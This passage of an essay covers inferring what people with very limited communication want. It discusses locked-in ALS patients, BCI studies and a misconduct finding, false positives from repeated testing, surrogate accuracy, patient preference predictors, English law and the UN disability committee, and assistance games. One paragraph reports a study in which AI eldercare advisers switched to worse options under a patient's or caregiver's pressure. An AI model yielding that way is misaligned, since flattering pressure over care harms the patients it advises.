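The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, investigated after Spüler complained. According to DFG's *Scientific Misconduct*, the foundation concluded in September 2019 that Birbaumer and Chaudhary had recorded only some of the examinations on video, despite claiming to have recorded them all, and had left out a large amount of data without making this clear. It found misconduct in the 2017 paper and in a 2019 paper based on it. It barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants for five years and Chaudhary for three, and asked them to retract both papers. The publisher eventually retracted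 the papers itself. The foundation did not rule on whether the patients had communicated.

Birbaumer sued, and the two sides settled in March 2022, just as the implant study appeared. Some news coverage treated the new study as a rehabilitation, and Birbaumer told a journalist that they had won the case. The DFG rejected this. Under the settlement, Birbaumer accepted that the investigation had followed the rules, and the sanctions were to end early, on 1 January 2023. The court made no final finding about the misconduct, and each side kept its own view.

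This history is a reason for other laboratories to repeat the implant study, especially as Chaudhary was one of the three people who judged whether the text was intelligible. But it doesn't show that the implant study has the same flaw. The 2017 claim depended on a statistical test that gave a positive result on shuffled data, while the later claim is also supported by whole sentences, and the team published the firing rates and computer logs behind them.

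An independent group has since reported a completely locked-in man answering yes or no through EEG, but its evidence is much weaker. Liu, Racz and colleagues (2025), in *EEG-Based Auditory BCI for Communication in a Completely Locked-In Patient*, asked the man, who was 58 and had ALS, general-knowledge questions, such as whether a year has 1,000 days. He scored above chance in two sessions and at chance in the other two. In the last session he also answered all four questions about his own needs correctly, which a guesser would do one time in sixteen.

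The scoring was also generous. Nobody knew the right answers in advance, so after each answer his caretaker rated how much they trusted it, and the researchers counted the trusted answers as correct. Together, his answers formed a request for a lower-back massage. But each question depended on his previous answer, so random answers would also have produced a sensible request. On the same day, his answers to the general-knowledge questions were no better than chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that he tried harder when the questions mattered to him. That may be true, but the caretaker could have found an answer plausible even if the patient hadn't chosen it.

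### Passing by luck

Someone who is only guessing has a 0.6 per cent chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right in one test. The chance of doing so at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0059)^10, or about 6 per cent, in ten tests and 45 per cent in a hundred. A family that tries again every day, or a researcher who repeats sessions until one succeeds, will eventually see a score that high even if there is no signal.

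Families and researchers have good reasons to test repeatedly, since patients tire and their alertness changes. They can guard against lucky passes by deciding beforehand how many tests to run, and either counting all the answers together or raising the pass mark. If the mark is 18 out of 20, a guesser has about a 0.2 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten tests. But more people whose signals are real but unreliable will also fail if the mark is higher.

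In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten published methods for detecting from EEG recordings whether a patient is following commands. They ran the methods on recordings of patients who had been given no commands, so every positive result was false. Three of the methods gave positive results for between 14 and 23 per cent of the patients. With one of these, the share of patients with at least one positive result rose from 14 per cent after one run to 63 per cent after seven, close to the roughly 65 per cent expected if the runs were independent.

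Trying many decoders has the same effect as trying many days. A decoder is the program that turns brain activity into an answer, and its designer chooses which electrodes, frequencies and moments to use. If the designer tries many combinations on the same 20 answers and reports the best, some of that combination's success will be luck. One of the three methods, from *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, searches for the best settings for each patient. One version that Gorenshtein and colleagues built gave false positives for 42.5 per cent of recordings with the search and 14 per cent with settings fixed in advance.

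The remedy is to choose the decoder on one set of answers and test it on new ones. In a study by Séguin and colleagues, one patient scored 93 per cent in the trials used to set up the system, even though the researchers checked each trial with a decoder trained on the others. The same patient scored no better than chance in 30 new trials. A later analysis with fewer electrodes reached 87 per cent, but this fell to 63 per cent when the researchers removed the electrical traces of eye movements and blinks, so the decoder may have been detecting those movements rather than the patient's attention.

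Another of the three methods, like the 2017 study, treated related measurements as independent. Once Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, its false-positive rate fell from 23 to 0.8 per cent in a new group of patients. The corrected method still gave a positive result in 93 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between resting and imagining a movement. The exact rates depend on details that the original publications leave out, and two independent reconstructions of the same method sometimes disagreed widely. The false-positive rates also come from patients who heard no commands, so they may differ for patients who hear a command and don't follow it.

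Suppose 20 out of 100 unresponsive patients are conscious and a test detects 18 of them. If the test also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of the other 80, there will be four false positives, and 18 of the 22 positive results will be right. If it does so for 23 per cent, there will be about 18 false positives, and only about half of the positive results will be right. Doctors may use such a result when advising a family on whether to continue life support. A missed signal can do as much harm as a false positive. One of the stricter methods detected only nine of 47 awake stroke patients whom researchers had asked to imagine moving a hand.

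### Who still has only a few bits

Some paralysed people can now communicate quickly. Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Two People with Paralysis* describes an implant that turns attempted finger movements into typing. One user reached 110 characters a minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words. A language model tidies the output, which raises a separate question about whose words they are. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another man has used a speech implant on his own for two years and works full time.

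The table compares the typing implant with slower ones. The two middle rows are earlier results that Liu and colleagues cite.

| User | Characters a minute |
|---|---|
| Completely locked-in man (Chaudhary and colleagues) | 1.08 on average, in intelligible sessions |
| Person with ALS and some eye movement | 2 |
| Person with ALS and some mobility | 6.9 correct characters |
| Faster of two typists (Mass General Brigham) | 110 at best |

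The typing implant works because its users' brains still respond clearly when they try to move a finger. The completely locked-in man's brain did not, so better electronics might not have let him communicate as well as they do. His implant still recorded from many neurons, but Chaudhary and colleagues could use only one to four channels at a time. They suggest that the disease may have damaged the neurons, or that years without feedback from his muscles had changed how the neurons work.

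Most people who might benefit don't have an implant. Melby, Asok Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical evaluation of communication brain computer interfaces in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* that almost everyone with ALS eventually loses the ability to communicate, and that no communication interface has yet reached patients on a meaningful scale. Some of the researchers work for a company that makes implants, so they have little reason to understate progress.

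The largest group of people who can communicate few or no bits may be those who seem unconscious after a brain injury. Gorenshtein and colleagues estimate that 15 to 25 per cent of unresponsive patients show signs of following commands. That range comes from brain tests, so it depends on how often the tests give false positives. The neurologist Jan Claassen and colleagues at Columbia University published one such test, which uses EEG, in 2019. It did fairly well when Gorenshtein and colleagues checked it, with false positives in 7 per cent of one group and 3 per cent of another.

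Claassen's team has tried to give such patients a signal they can use. Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) reports on 41 unresponsive patients who wore EEG electrodes a few days after a brain injury. A recorded voice asked them to change the pitch of a beeping tone by trying to open and close their hands. After brief training, about one in three could do it, including every patient in whom a separate test had found signs of hidden consciousness. The patients can't yet use the tone to answer questions. Families and patients who took part suggested using a loved one's voice and adding ways to detect pain and hunger.

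## Filling in what the principal cannot say

The German man with the brain implant communicated about one character a minute, so he could comment on only a few of the things other people did for him each day. His family and nurses had to work out what he wanted for the rest. Even someone with a reliable signal leaves most wishes unstated, and an assistant infers them from its prior. A good prior can greatly reduce the number of answers the assistant needs, as the example of the 1,000 goals showed, but a bad one can lead it to disregard the answers it gets.

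### Where a prior can come from

Suppose a man has just become locked in and has not yet found a way to answer questions, and his caregiver has to judge whether he wants to stay on a ventilator. The caregiver could use several kinds of evidence, each with its own assumptions.

| Source of the prior | What the caregiver has to assume |
|---|---|
| What people in general say they would want | He is typical, and people can imagine his situation |
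| What people living with the condition say | He will come to see it as they do, and those who answer surveys resemble those who don't |
| What his relatives think he wants | They know his views on this subject and can set aside their own |
| What he said or wrote earlier | He had a situation like this in mind and has not changed his view |
| A model trained on his words | His words contain clues to the answer, and the model relies on them more than on what other people write |

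The principal's own past words may not show what he wants now. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) notes that most people never write an advance directive, a statement of the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide, and that an existing directive may not cover the situation that arises. People also change their minds, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways.

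The sources for filling in what a principal cannot say depend on the principal. A software developer may have left years of code reviews for an agent to learn from. A one-year-old has never put their wishes into words, so a parent has to rely on knowing this child and on what other children want.

### How a prior can silence an unusual wish

The German man's answers were 86.6 per cent reliable in practice. Suppose a caregiver thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that someone with equally reliable answers would like to spend the day alone, and asks him. If he answers yes, Bayes' rule raises the probability to about 25 per cent. A second yes raises it to 69 per cent and a third to 93 per cent, provided the errors are independent. An assistant that asks once and then acts on the more likely preference will bring in visitors whichever answer he gives, so the effort he spends answering is wasted.

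This assistant does well on average. Among 1,000 people, 50 of whom want to be alone, it is right about the 950 who want company and wrong about all 50 who don't. An assistant that obeyed the first answer would satisfy 43 of the 50 but would be right about only 866 people overall, because it would misread 127 of those who wanted company. A better assistant would repeat the question after a yes and leave the person alone only after three yeses in a row. This rule satisfies about 32 of the 50, and the other 18 lose out because at least one of their answers goes wrong. It wrongly isolates about two of the 950 who want company, and needs only one answer from 83 per cent of people.

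The 5 per cent prior in this example is correct, but it still puts the same 50 people at a disadvantage every time. People with rarer wishes are at a greater disadvantage, since a wish with a prior of one in 1,000 needs four yeses before it becomes more likely than not. If the assistant never considered a wish, the wish has a prior of zero and no number of answers can raise it.

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, and asked their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, to predict their answers. The surrogates correctly predicted 96 per cent of the patients' choices. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting yes for everyone would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused. Patients were more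 divided about joining one kind of clinical trial, and on that question the surrogates agreed with them no more often than chance would predict.

### What outsiders expect of a disabled life

People with severe disabilities often report a better life than others expect, a pattern known as the disability paradox. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, interviewed 19 Polish people whom ALS had left locked in. Most answered by eye tracker, blinking or both, in sessions of three to four hours. On a scale from −5 (the worst time of their lives) to +5 (the best), 11 rated their present life at 1 or higher and eight rated it below zero. Seventeen would again choose invasive ventilation (through an opening in the windpipe) and tube feeding. The other two used a breathing mask and had decided against invasive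 ventilation and tube feeding.

The researchers also asked each patient's caregiver, usually a partner or close relative, to predict the patient's answers. Caregivers significantly overestimated how depressed the patients were (p = 0.004). They also rated quality of life lower than the patients did, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.20). The study's summary says caregivers significantly underestimated well-being, but this is true only of the depression scores. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues cite earlier work in which caregivers projected their own mood onto the patient.

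Nineteen people are a small and unusual sample. The researchers contacted 103 caregivers and heard from 25, and everyone they interviewed lived with a caregiver. People who had refused ventilation and died could not take part. But 12 of the 19 had received invasive ventilation in an emergency, seven of them with no information about it beforehand, so the sample was not limited to people who had wanted it from the start.

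People who have to imagine such a life often judge it very differently. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most of the seriously ill patients rated depending on a breathing tube or a feeding tube as equal to or worse than death. The Polish answers are the better starting point for a man who already lives with both, because they come from people in his position. They are less helpful for someone deciding whether to accept a ventilator, since they leave out people who refused one.

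An assistant that corrects for other people's pessimism can also discount what the person says. If it starts with a prior of 17 out of 19 that the man wants to continue and asks him once, a "no" that is 86.6 per cent reliable still leaves a 57 per cent chance that he does. With a prior of 40 per cent, the same "no" would leave a 9 per cent chance. Two of the 19 participants had a clinically relevant wish to die sooner, and about a quarter had clinically relevant depression. An assistant that had learned only that locked-in people usually want to live could easily miss someone who didn't.

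### How well relatives know

In many countries a surrogate must use *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that the surrogate ought to decide the same way. In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed studies of how well surrogates answer the factual question. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, researchers in these studies asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios where they could no longer decide, and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. The 16 studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, and more than 90 per cent of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

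*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did better on scenarios about the patient's current health (79 per cent) than on those about dementia (58 per cent). Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71 per cent across studies, with a range of 33 to 100 per cent.

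Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance. On a yes/no question where opinion is evenly divided, a surrogate who is right 68 per cent of the time is clearly better than a coin toss, but provides only about 0.1 bits, compared with 0.43 for an answer that is 86.6 per cent reliable. Suppose a wife says that her husband would refuse a treatment, and wives like her are right 68 per cent of the time. The assistant should then start from a 32 per cent chance that he wants it, and a single yes from him raises this to 75 per cent. To justify starting from 5 per cent, she would have to be right about such questions 95 per cent of the time. An assistant that mistakes a relative's confidence for accuracy will therefore demand two or three answers from the husband when one should have been enough.

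The evidence on whether talking beforehand helps is mixed. The 2006 review found no benefit from a single informal conversation, and *I Wish I Knew* cites a study of couples in which advance planning did not predict how well partners knew each other's wishes. Two small studies in the dementia review were more encouraging. In one, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were more accurate. In the other, with 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher.

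Some surrogates may sincerely recommend what they think is best without trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that surrogates' own values, and their assumptions about life with dementia, seem to influence what they recommend. An assistant that uses a caregiver's advice as a prior should therefore ask specifically what the patient would say.

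AI advisers may not distinguish well between the two people either. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested them on 112 eldercare cases in which either the patient or a caregiver could be speaking. When the speaker pressed for a worse option, the share of conversations in which the adviser switched within five turns rose from about 15 to about 45 per cent, whether the patient or the caregiver was speaking. A caregiver can press a point for five turns much more easily than a patient who answers by blinking.

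### Predicting from a person's own words

Researchers have proposed using software to support or replace the relative's guess. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and the first detailed proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They proposed surveying many people about hypothetical treatments and building a patient preference predictor, which would use characteristics such as age, religion and education to estimate what a particular patient would want. Critics argued that even an accurate guess does not respect a patient's autonomy if it is based on what similar people want and not on the patient's own reasons.

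Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 with a personalised version, called the P4. Their example is a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for six months and left no directive. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A predictor based on demographics might show that most young women like her would not want it. The P4 would instead be a language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on text by or about her. This could include emails, social media posts, health records, answers to questionnaires, choices in games designed to reveal values, and information from people close to her. Designers could give medical records more influence by training the model on them more times. The model would estimate which treatment she would choose, how she would want others to make the decision, and how certain she would be about both.

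Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say in their fullest reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), that they have not yet finished and formally tested a prototype. The closest test comes from a team that included two of those critics, Starke and Jox. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The team used other machine-learning methods rather than a language model, and built one predictor from demographics, one from data that health records would probably contain, and one from richer personal information. The best predictor was 70.6 per cent accurate, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners. By the same arithmetic as for the wife's guess, one "yes" from the patient should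 still outweigh a "no" from a predictor this accurate.

Tests of language models have given mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 some of a cancer patient's choices between treatments and asked it to predict others. It was right 53 per cent of the time after five sample choices, 64 per cent after ten, and about 70 per cent in the main experiments, which used 28. Their *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* found 75.5 per cent accuracy for kidney transplants after one previous choice and 80 per cent after five. These "patients" were synthetic. The researchers generated their choices from data on real patients, which may have made the choices more regular than real people's. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

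*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models hardly improved at predicting an individual's moral choices after seeing 20 examples of them. A small neural network fitted to the same examples reached 82 per cent accuracy in one version of the test and 76 per cent in another. The examples therefore contained enough information about the person, but the language models failed to use it.

This supports an objection from Starke and Jox, who worry that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the views most common in its original training data. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a pilot study, found that language models used in medicine differ in their default values and in how much a patient's stated preference influences them. Earp and colleagues regard the fallback as a technical problem that designers can reduce by adjusting the fine-tuning, and say that only experiments can show how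 serious it is.

Marchegiani (2026) presents the worry as a dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the woman's messages reveal what she would want, her family should read them directly, because fine-tuning discards who she was talking to, when, and whether she was joking. If they don't, the model will substitute what people in general want, while sounding like her. Marchegiani proposes software that searches a person's records and shows the relevant statements word for word, with dates and context, leaving the family and doctors to interpret them.

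The dilemma is weaker for evidence between these extremes. Ten remarks might each be only 1.5 times as likely from someone who would refuse tube feeding as from someone who would accept it. No single remark would settle the question, but ten independent ones would together multiply the odds of refusal by about 58. A family reading the messages might not notice this, while a good model could. But one person's remarks are rarely independent, and a model that assumed they were would be badly overconfident. Showing the family the messages alongside the estimate would at least let them check where it came from.

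Critics also doubt that anyone could confirm a prediction about a patient who can no longer be consulted. Earp and colleagues accept this, but point out that it applies equally to relatives' predictions. They suggest comparing both methods on people who can still answer. They concede that the case for a P4 is strongest if it clearly predicts better than relatives, although one that only matched them would still help patients who have no relatives to ask. Other objections concern consent and the use of social media, where people often present an edited version of themselves. Earp and colleagues propose letting people decide in advance whether to have a P4 and which records it may use.

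Confirmation is a much smaller problem for someone who can still send a few bits. Earp and colleagues welcome one suggestion in which a predictor drafts an advance directive for the person to approve or edit. Lisa could accept or reject each line with her eyebrow, which would take far less effort than spelling out the directive, though it would leave open whether an approved line is really hers. Her rejections would also show where the predictor was wrong about her.

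None of this was in clinical use when *Patient preference predictors revisited* reviewed the field 18 years after the first proposal. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea, but they wanted to control how it was used. The other five said they would not use a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

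### What the law tells an assistant to do

Consider a man who used to say he would never live on a ventilator. He is now locked in, and when his doctor asks whether to continue ventilation, he blinks yes. His family is sure he would refuse.

In England and Wales, the first question under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is whether he can make this decision himself. He is presumed able to unless someone shows, on the balance of probabilities, that an impairment of his mind or brain leaves him unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision by any means, including a blink. If he can make the decision, his yes settles the matter, even if his family thinks it unwise. They may not treat him as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help him, which would include testing the blink and repeating the question.

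If he does lack capacity, his doctors must act in his *best interests*. The Act deliberately leaves this term undefined, as its official explanatory notes acknowledge. The decision-maker has to consider his past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything relevant he wrote while he had capacity, along with his beliefs and values, and should consult the people caring for him where practicable. The Act also forbids unjustified assumptions drawn from his condition, which should rule out the idea that nobody could want to live like this. But it does not say how much weight each consideration should have. A doctor could be 93 per cent sure that he wants the ventilator and still lawfully conclude that it is not in his best interests. (Formal advance refusals of treatment come under separate sections.)

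The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects this two-stage approach because it holds that the legal right to decide does not depend on decision-making skill. Its general comment objects that tests of understanding and weighing discriminate against disabled people and are wrongly treated as assessing the inner workings of a mind. United Nations (2018) corrected an "and" in the comment to an "or", so a system now counts as substitute decision-making if it either takes away someone's legal right to make even a single decision or decides by objective best interests. The English Act is such a system under that wording. Many countries still have substitute decision-making, and in 2025 the Committee was pressing Finland to replace guardianship, according to the International Disability Alliance (2025).

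The Committee wants supported decision-making instead. The man could choose people he trusts to explain the options and help him communicate, or he could decline their help. Supporters may not decide for him, and the law has to protect him from threats, deception and manipulation while respecting his right to take risks. His yes would therefore count whether or not he could pass a test of capacity. If his answer stayed unclear and others had to use the "best interpretation" standard, they would treat his old remark and his family's opinion as evidence of what he wants, not as reasons to give him something else for his own good.

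Under both standards, the assistant should ask again before relying on its prior if a single yes leaves the probability at 25 per cent, because the Act requires all practicable steps and the Committee requires significant efforts. The standards differ when the assistant is reasonably sure what he wants but doubts that he understands the decision. Under the Act, his wish then becomes one consideration among several, while the Committee would have the assistant follow it.

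The Committee's standard is less clear when the man's past and present wishes conflict and his present answer is hard to read. The Committee says a person should specify in an advance directive when it takes effect and when it lapses, but the man gave no such instructions when he made his remark at the dinner table. He may have been sincere both times, so more evidence about what he meant then and what he means now would not by itself settle which wish his family should follow. This is why Skowron's point that the "best" interpretation is not simply the most accurate one matters here.

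## Reading a signal as evidence of a goal

Suppose a woman who can move one hand a little pushes her cup towards the edge of the table. She may be making room for a book, or she may have noticed her caregiver watching and want a refill. To apply Bayes' rule, the caregiver needs to know how likely she is to push the cup in each case. In the blanket example, earlier tests showed how often the woman's eyebrow went up when she meant yes. Nobody has run such tests for pushing the cup, so the caregiver has to assume something about how people with a given wish behave, and assistance games make such assumptions explicit.

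### The rules of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an assistance game by these parts:

- a set of states s, which describe the world, including where the cup is
- a set of actions for the principal, a_H, and another for the assistant, a_R
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible goals θ, and a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players receive
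- a prior over starting states and goals, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, chance picks a state and a goal, and only the principal sees the goal. Then both players act, see what the other did and receive the same reward, and the world moves to its next state. This repeats, and the players want the largest expected total of discounted rewards. After each of the principal's actions, the assistant updates its belief b, the probabilities it gives to the goals:

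new b(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, θ) × b(θ).

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some best pair of strategies depends on the past only through the current state and this belief. (The off-switch game, about when an assistant should let itself be stopped, belongs to the same family.)

The term P(a_H | s, θ) is the assumption about how people behave. The usual choice is noisy rationality, which Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, take from psychology and econometrics. A noisily rational person usually picks the better option, and errs more often when the options are close in value:

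P(a_H | s, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a_H; θ)).

Q is the total reward the person can expect after the action, and β is the rationality parameter. Suppose asking for tea is worth one unit more to a woman than asking for coffee. If β is 0, she asks for tea half the time. If β is 1, she does so 73 per cent of the time, and if it is 5, more than 99 per cent. As β grows without limit, she stops making mistakes, and if several options are equally good, she picks one at random.

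### Literal and pragmatic reading

A literal reading treats the principal as pursuing the goal alone, without trying to inform the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show why a principal who knows a robot is learning should behave differently. The principal makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose a person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A literal robot that thought all preferences equally likely would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. An assistant uses a pragmatic reading when it expects people to choose their actions partly to inform it.

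In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac show how much can depend on which reading the assistant uses. A principal and an assistant are building one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each of them will add one more. Shape A has both new blocks beside the stack. Shape B has one beside it and one on top, added in either order. Suppose the assistant gives A a prior of 20 per cent. The principal wants A and puts her block beside the stack.

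Under a literal reading, someone who wants A would certainly do this, while someone who wants B would do it half the time, because B has two equally good moves.

- She wants A: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
- She wants B: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- Posterior probability that she wants A: 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 0.33

The assistant still thinks B is more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes B, the wrong shape. If she had put her own block on top, the assistant would have been certain of B and put the last block beside the stack, so she gets B whatever she does. Being more rational can't help her, because the calculation already assumes that she never makes a mistake.

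If the prior on A is b, the posterior on A after her move is at most 2b/(1 + b). This is above one half only if b is above one third, so below that prior the literal assistant always builds B. More generally, if A has k best moves, B has m, and every best move for A is also a best move for B, the posterior on A is at most mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). When k and m are equal, the assistant learns nothing about her goal from the move.

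To get a pragmatic reading, Lazarski and Fisac first imagine a principal who expects a literal assistant that sometimes makes mistakes. With the 20 per cent prior and one of their settings for how often it errs, their formulas give the chance that this assistant finishes correctly when the principal wants B. The chance is 88 per cent if she puts her block on top, which makes the assistant sure of B, and 66 per cent if she puts it beside the stack, which leaves the assistant less sure. Someone who wants B should therefore put her block on top. An assistant that works this out can conclude that a block beside the stack means A, whatever its prior was.

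The assistant becomes certain of the goal only if the principal never errs. With the same settings and a rationality parameter of 5, the posterior probability of A is about 71 per cent. With a parameter of 1, the probability is about 31 per cent, and the assistant still builds B.

If the principal doesn't err, a single action is enough to identify the goal under two conditions. First, once she takes the literal assistant's reaction into account, each goal must have best actions that are not also best for any other goal. Second, the pair must still be able to earn as much when she signals the goal as if the assistant had known it from the start. Lazarski and Fisac prove that the resulting strategies are then optimal for the whole game, and that a computer can find them quickly.

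The first condition requires at least as many actions as goals, so a person who can only twitch or keep still can meet it for at most two goals. The counting limit implies that she would need at least three turns for eight goals, but Lazarski and Fisac leave multi-step games to future work.

Fisac and colleagues earlier compared the two readings in a simulated kitchen, where a person wants one of four recipes and only the robot can toast bread or purée tomatoes. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right meal.

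| Rationality parameter | Literal robot, person acts as if alone | Pragmatic robot, person informs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Person never errs | 71% | 100% |

When the person was very erratic, neither pair did much better than picking a recipe at random. The simulated person in the last column behaved exactly as the robot expected, but a real person may not.

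### When the principal is not teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the assistant is wrong about whether the person is trying to inform it. In the block game with a 20 per cent prior on A and no slips, the assistant builds the right shape this often:

| | Principal informs the assistant | Principal acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic reading | 100% | 60% |
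| Literal reading | 80% | 80% |

The literal assistant always builds B, which is what 80 per cent of people want. The pragmatic assistant goes wrong when someone who wants B puts her block beside the stack without intending it as a signal.

Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds in every game where both players share a reward, so reading a teaching person literally is never worse than reading a non-teaching person pragmatically. The proof first notes that the pragmatic assistant is by definition the best partner for a teacher, so a literal one can do no better. Next, it shows that a teacher does at least as well with a literal assistant as a non-teacher does. Finally, the literal assistant is the best partner for a non-teacher, so a pragmatic one can do no better.

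The theorem does not determine how often people teach. In the block game, the pragmatic reading does better on average if more than half of principals teach. If the prior on A is 5 per cent, that threshold rises to about 89 per cent, because many more people want B and could set off a false alarm.

Milli and Dragan tested the readings on data from 60 online participants who moved through a grid towards a goal. Each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted points, which made eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own route. The others knew that another person would learn the rules by watching them and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. The assistant had to guess the rules from each participant's route.

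As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal assistant also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. This may be partly because people teach in different ways, or forget to. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal assistant's hardly changed. The pragmatic assistant was still more accurate in that simulation, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified.

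An obvious fix is to have the assistant assume a mixture of teaching and not teaching. The mixture predicted people's moves much better, but the assistant's guesses about the rules did not improve. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences. In their example, the assistant gives two goals equal priors although one is twice as common in the data. The less accurate model leads to better inferences because its error happens to cancel the error in the prior. A better model of behaviour may therefore not improve the assistant's inferences if the prior is wrong.

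Lazarski and Fisac reply that, however accurate its model of people, a pragmatic assistant responds more to what the principal does than a literal one does, and so gives her more control over the result. In the block game, a person who wants A can always get it from a pragmatic assistant, but never from a literal one with a 20 per cent prior. Someone who wanted B and got A by accident could put her block on top next time.

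This reply uses a different standard from the objection. Milli and Dragan count how often the assistant is right about people as they are, while Lazarski and Fisac ask whether a person could get what she wants if she knew how. Their standard favours people with unusual wishes, whom a literal assistant can fail every time. But a person benefits only if she can discover how the assistant interprets her and control the action it responds to. Lazarski and Fisac support the reply with proofs and a simulation, but have not tested it on people.

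The better reading also depends on the signal. Lisa's eyebrow twitch has no practical effect, so a person acting alone would have no reason to make it, and a caregiver can safely assume that a deliberate twitch is a message. A glance at the window may not be meant as a message. The pushed cup is the hardest to interpret, because pushing it could be useful in itself or meant for someone to see.

### Larger games

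Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with about ten or twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10^400. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Correctly placing or removing a block earns a point and each mistake loses one, whether the person or the assistant makes the move.

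An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated predicting from acting. Their assistant uses a neural network to estimate which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training it simulates possible sequences of moves and favours those with the best expected reward. With a simulated person, it built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the number of times the person had to place or remove a block from 200 to 158.

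The researchers also had to decide how to simulate the person. A noisily rational model predicted people's moves poorly and built too fast, completing 96 per cent of a house in five minutes when real people had completed 42 per cent. A model trained to imitate recordings of five people predicted moves much better but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and completed 44 per cent in five minutes.

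Sixteen people then tried the assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained with this combined model. Each person built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. The other four, in varying order, were alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with a human expert. Participants weren't told which helper they had. They rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0, and needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They were impressed that after they removed one or two misplaced blocks, the new assistant removed others like them. The imitator was a weak comparison because it was trained on only a few recorded sessions of human help.

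Houses have a lot in common, so the assistant starts with a good prior over the 10^400 goals, and the person keeps sending signals. The number of goals therefore doesn't show that the assistant can work from very little evidence. The game has over 20,000 actions, so one action could carry up to 14 bits, although most actions are impossible at any given moment. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit.

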